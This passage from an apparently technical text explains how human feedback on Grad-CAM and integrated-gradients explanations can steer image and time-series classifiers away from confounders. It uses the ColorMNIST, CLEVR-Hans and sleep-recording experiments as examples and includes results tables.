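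Whether it is better to mark relevant or irrelevant regions probably depends on what the person knows. The plant physiologist could identify irrelevant parts of the image without knowing every sign of the disease. Marking the relevant region discourages the model from using confounders that nobody has noticed, as long as they lie outside that region. On the skin-cancer images, Friedrich and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps pointed to the lesion more reliably after a reward than after a penalty.

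### The wrong property in the right place

Neither kind of mask can separate a confounder from a relevant feature when both occupy the same pixels, a limit that also affected the X-ray experiments. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates the problem with ColorMNIST, in which every digit has its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. A convolutional network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images. In one example, it classified a 0 as a 9 because the 0 had the colour of the training 9s. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the digit, which is the region a person would want the network to use, so there was no wrong region for a person to mark.

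Switching to another explainer that scores whole pixels would not help, because its map would not show whether the network used the digit's shape or its colour.

To study this problem, Stammer and colleagues created CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. One class always contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in every training image but can be any colour in the test images. In another class, a small sphere is always metal in the training images but can be rubber in the test images. The dataset has versions with three and seven classes.

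They compared a convolutional network with one that first converts each scene into a table of objects and their attributes, such as size, shape, colour and material. A second part then classifies the scene from this table. Integrated gradients score each attribute of each object, so a person correcting the model can mark the cube as relevant but its colour as irrelevant. The results table gives test accuracy in percent.

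| Network | Simulated correction | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | None | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Convolutional | Masks of the relevant objects | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| Attribute-based | None | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Attribute-based | Relevant attributes | 91.3 | 95.0 |

With three classes, masks barely changed accuracy, although the maps focused more clearly on the relevant objects. With seven classes, masks raised accuracy by 4.8 points, possibly because some of the errors involved the wrong object. Correcting attributes helped on both datasets. On three classes, the correction accounts for 9.6 points of the attribute-based network's advantage over the masked convolutional network. Most of the rest comes from the attribute-based design, which was already more accurate before the correction.

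A person can also apply an attribute correction to the whole dataset at once. Stammer and colleagues tested this with the rule that grey should never matter. Accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Because the overall figure is the average of the three classes, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The network may have started assigning too many scenes to the corrected class. The results varied widely between runs, but they show why a correct rule still needs testing on classes it was not meant to change.

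For this approach, Stammer and colleagues had to train the object detector on scenes with labelled attributes, and a person can correct only the attributes in the table. If the designers left out a confounder, such as the direction of the light, the table would have no entry for a person to mark.

### Confounders in time and in frequency

Time series have a similar problem. A mask can cover a few seconds of a recording, but a constant hum is present throughout, so a mask that covered the hum would also cover everything else. Kraus and colleagues therefore let people mark frequencies as well as time steps. They compute an integrated-gradients map $e(x)$ over time and apply a Fourier transform, which splits it into waves of different frequencies, $\hat e(x)$. With masks $a$ for time and $\hat a$ for frequency, training minimises

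$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{D}\sum_x \lVert a\odot e(x)\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{D}\sum_x \lVert \hat a\odot \hat e(x)\rVert^2$$

where $D$ is the number of examples. The full method allows separate masks for the real and imaginary parts of the transform.

The exact form of the explainer matters here. Suppose a linear network has weights $\cos(\omega t)$, so that it responds to a wave of frequency $\omega$, and the input is the same wave. With a baseline of zero, ordinary integrated gradients give

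$$\cos^2(\omega t) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(2\omega t)$$

The map contains a wave at $2\omega$, twice the frequency the network relies on, and nothing at $\omega$, so a person who correctly marked $\omega$ would penalise nothing. Kraus and colleagues instead multiply the average gradient by the absolute difference between the input and the baseline. The map is then $\cos(\omega t)\,|\cos(\omega t)|$, which is mostly a wave at $\omega$, so a mask on $\omega$ would work.

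Frequency feedback usually helped when a dataset had only a frequency confounder. On a fault-detection task, the confounder lowered one network's test accuracy to 72%, and frequency feedback raised it to 98%, the same as for a network trained without the confounder.

Feedback in one domain can miss a confounder in the other. Kraus and colleagues added confounders in both domains to a dataset of sleep recordings and removed them from the test data.

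| Feedback | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| Time only | 94% | 24% |
| Frequency only | 100% | 4% |
| Time and frequency | 47% | 48% |
| No confounders, no feedback | 68% | 62% |

With frequency feedback alone, the network could still predict every training label from the time-domain confounder, and its test accuracy was lower than with no feedback. Only feedback in both domains recovered most of the lost accuracy. The masks came from the known confounders, so the experiment does not show whether people could find the right frequency in a map. A person who looked only at the frequency map would have had no reason to mark the time-domain confounder, and could not have detected it from the training accuracy, which was 100%.
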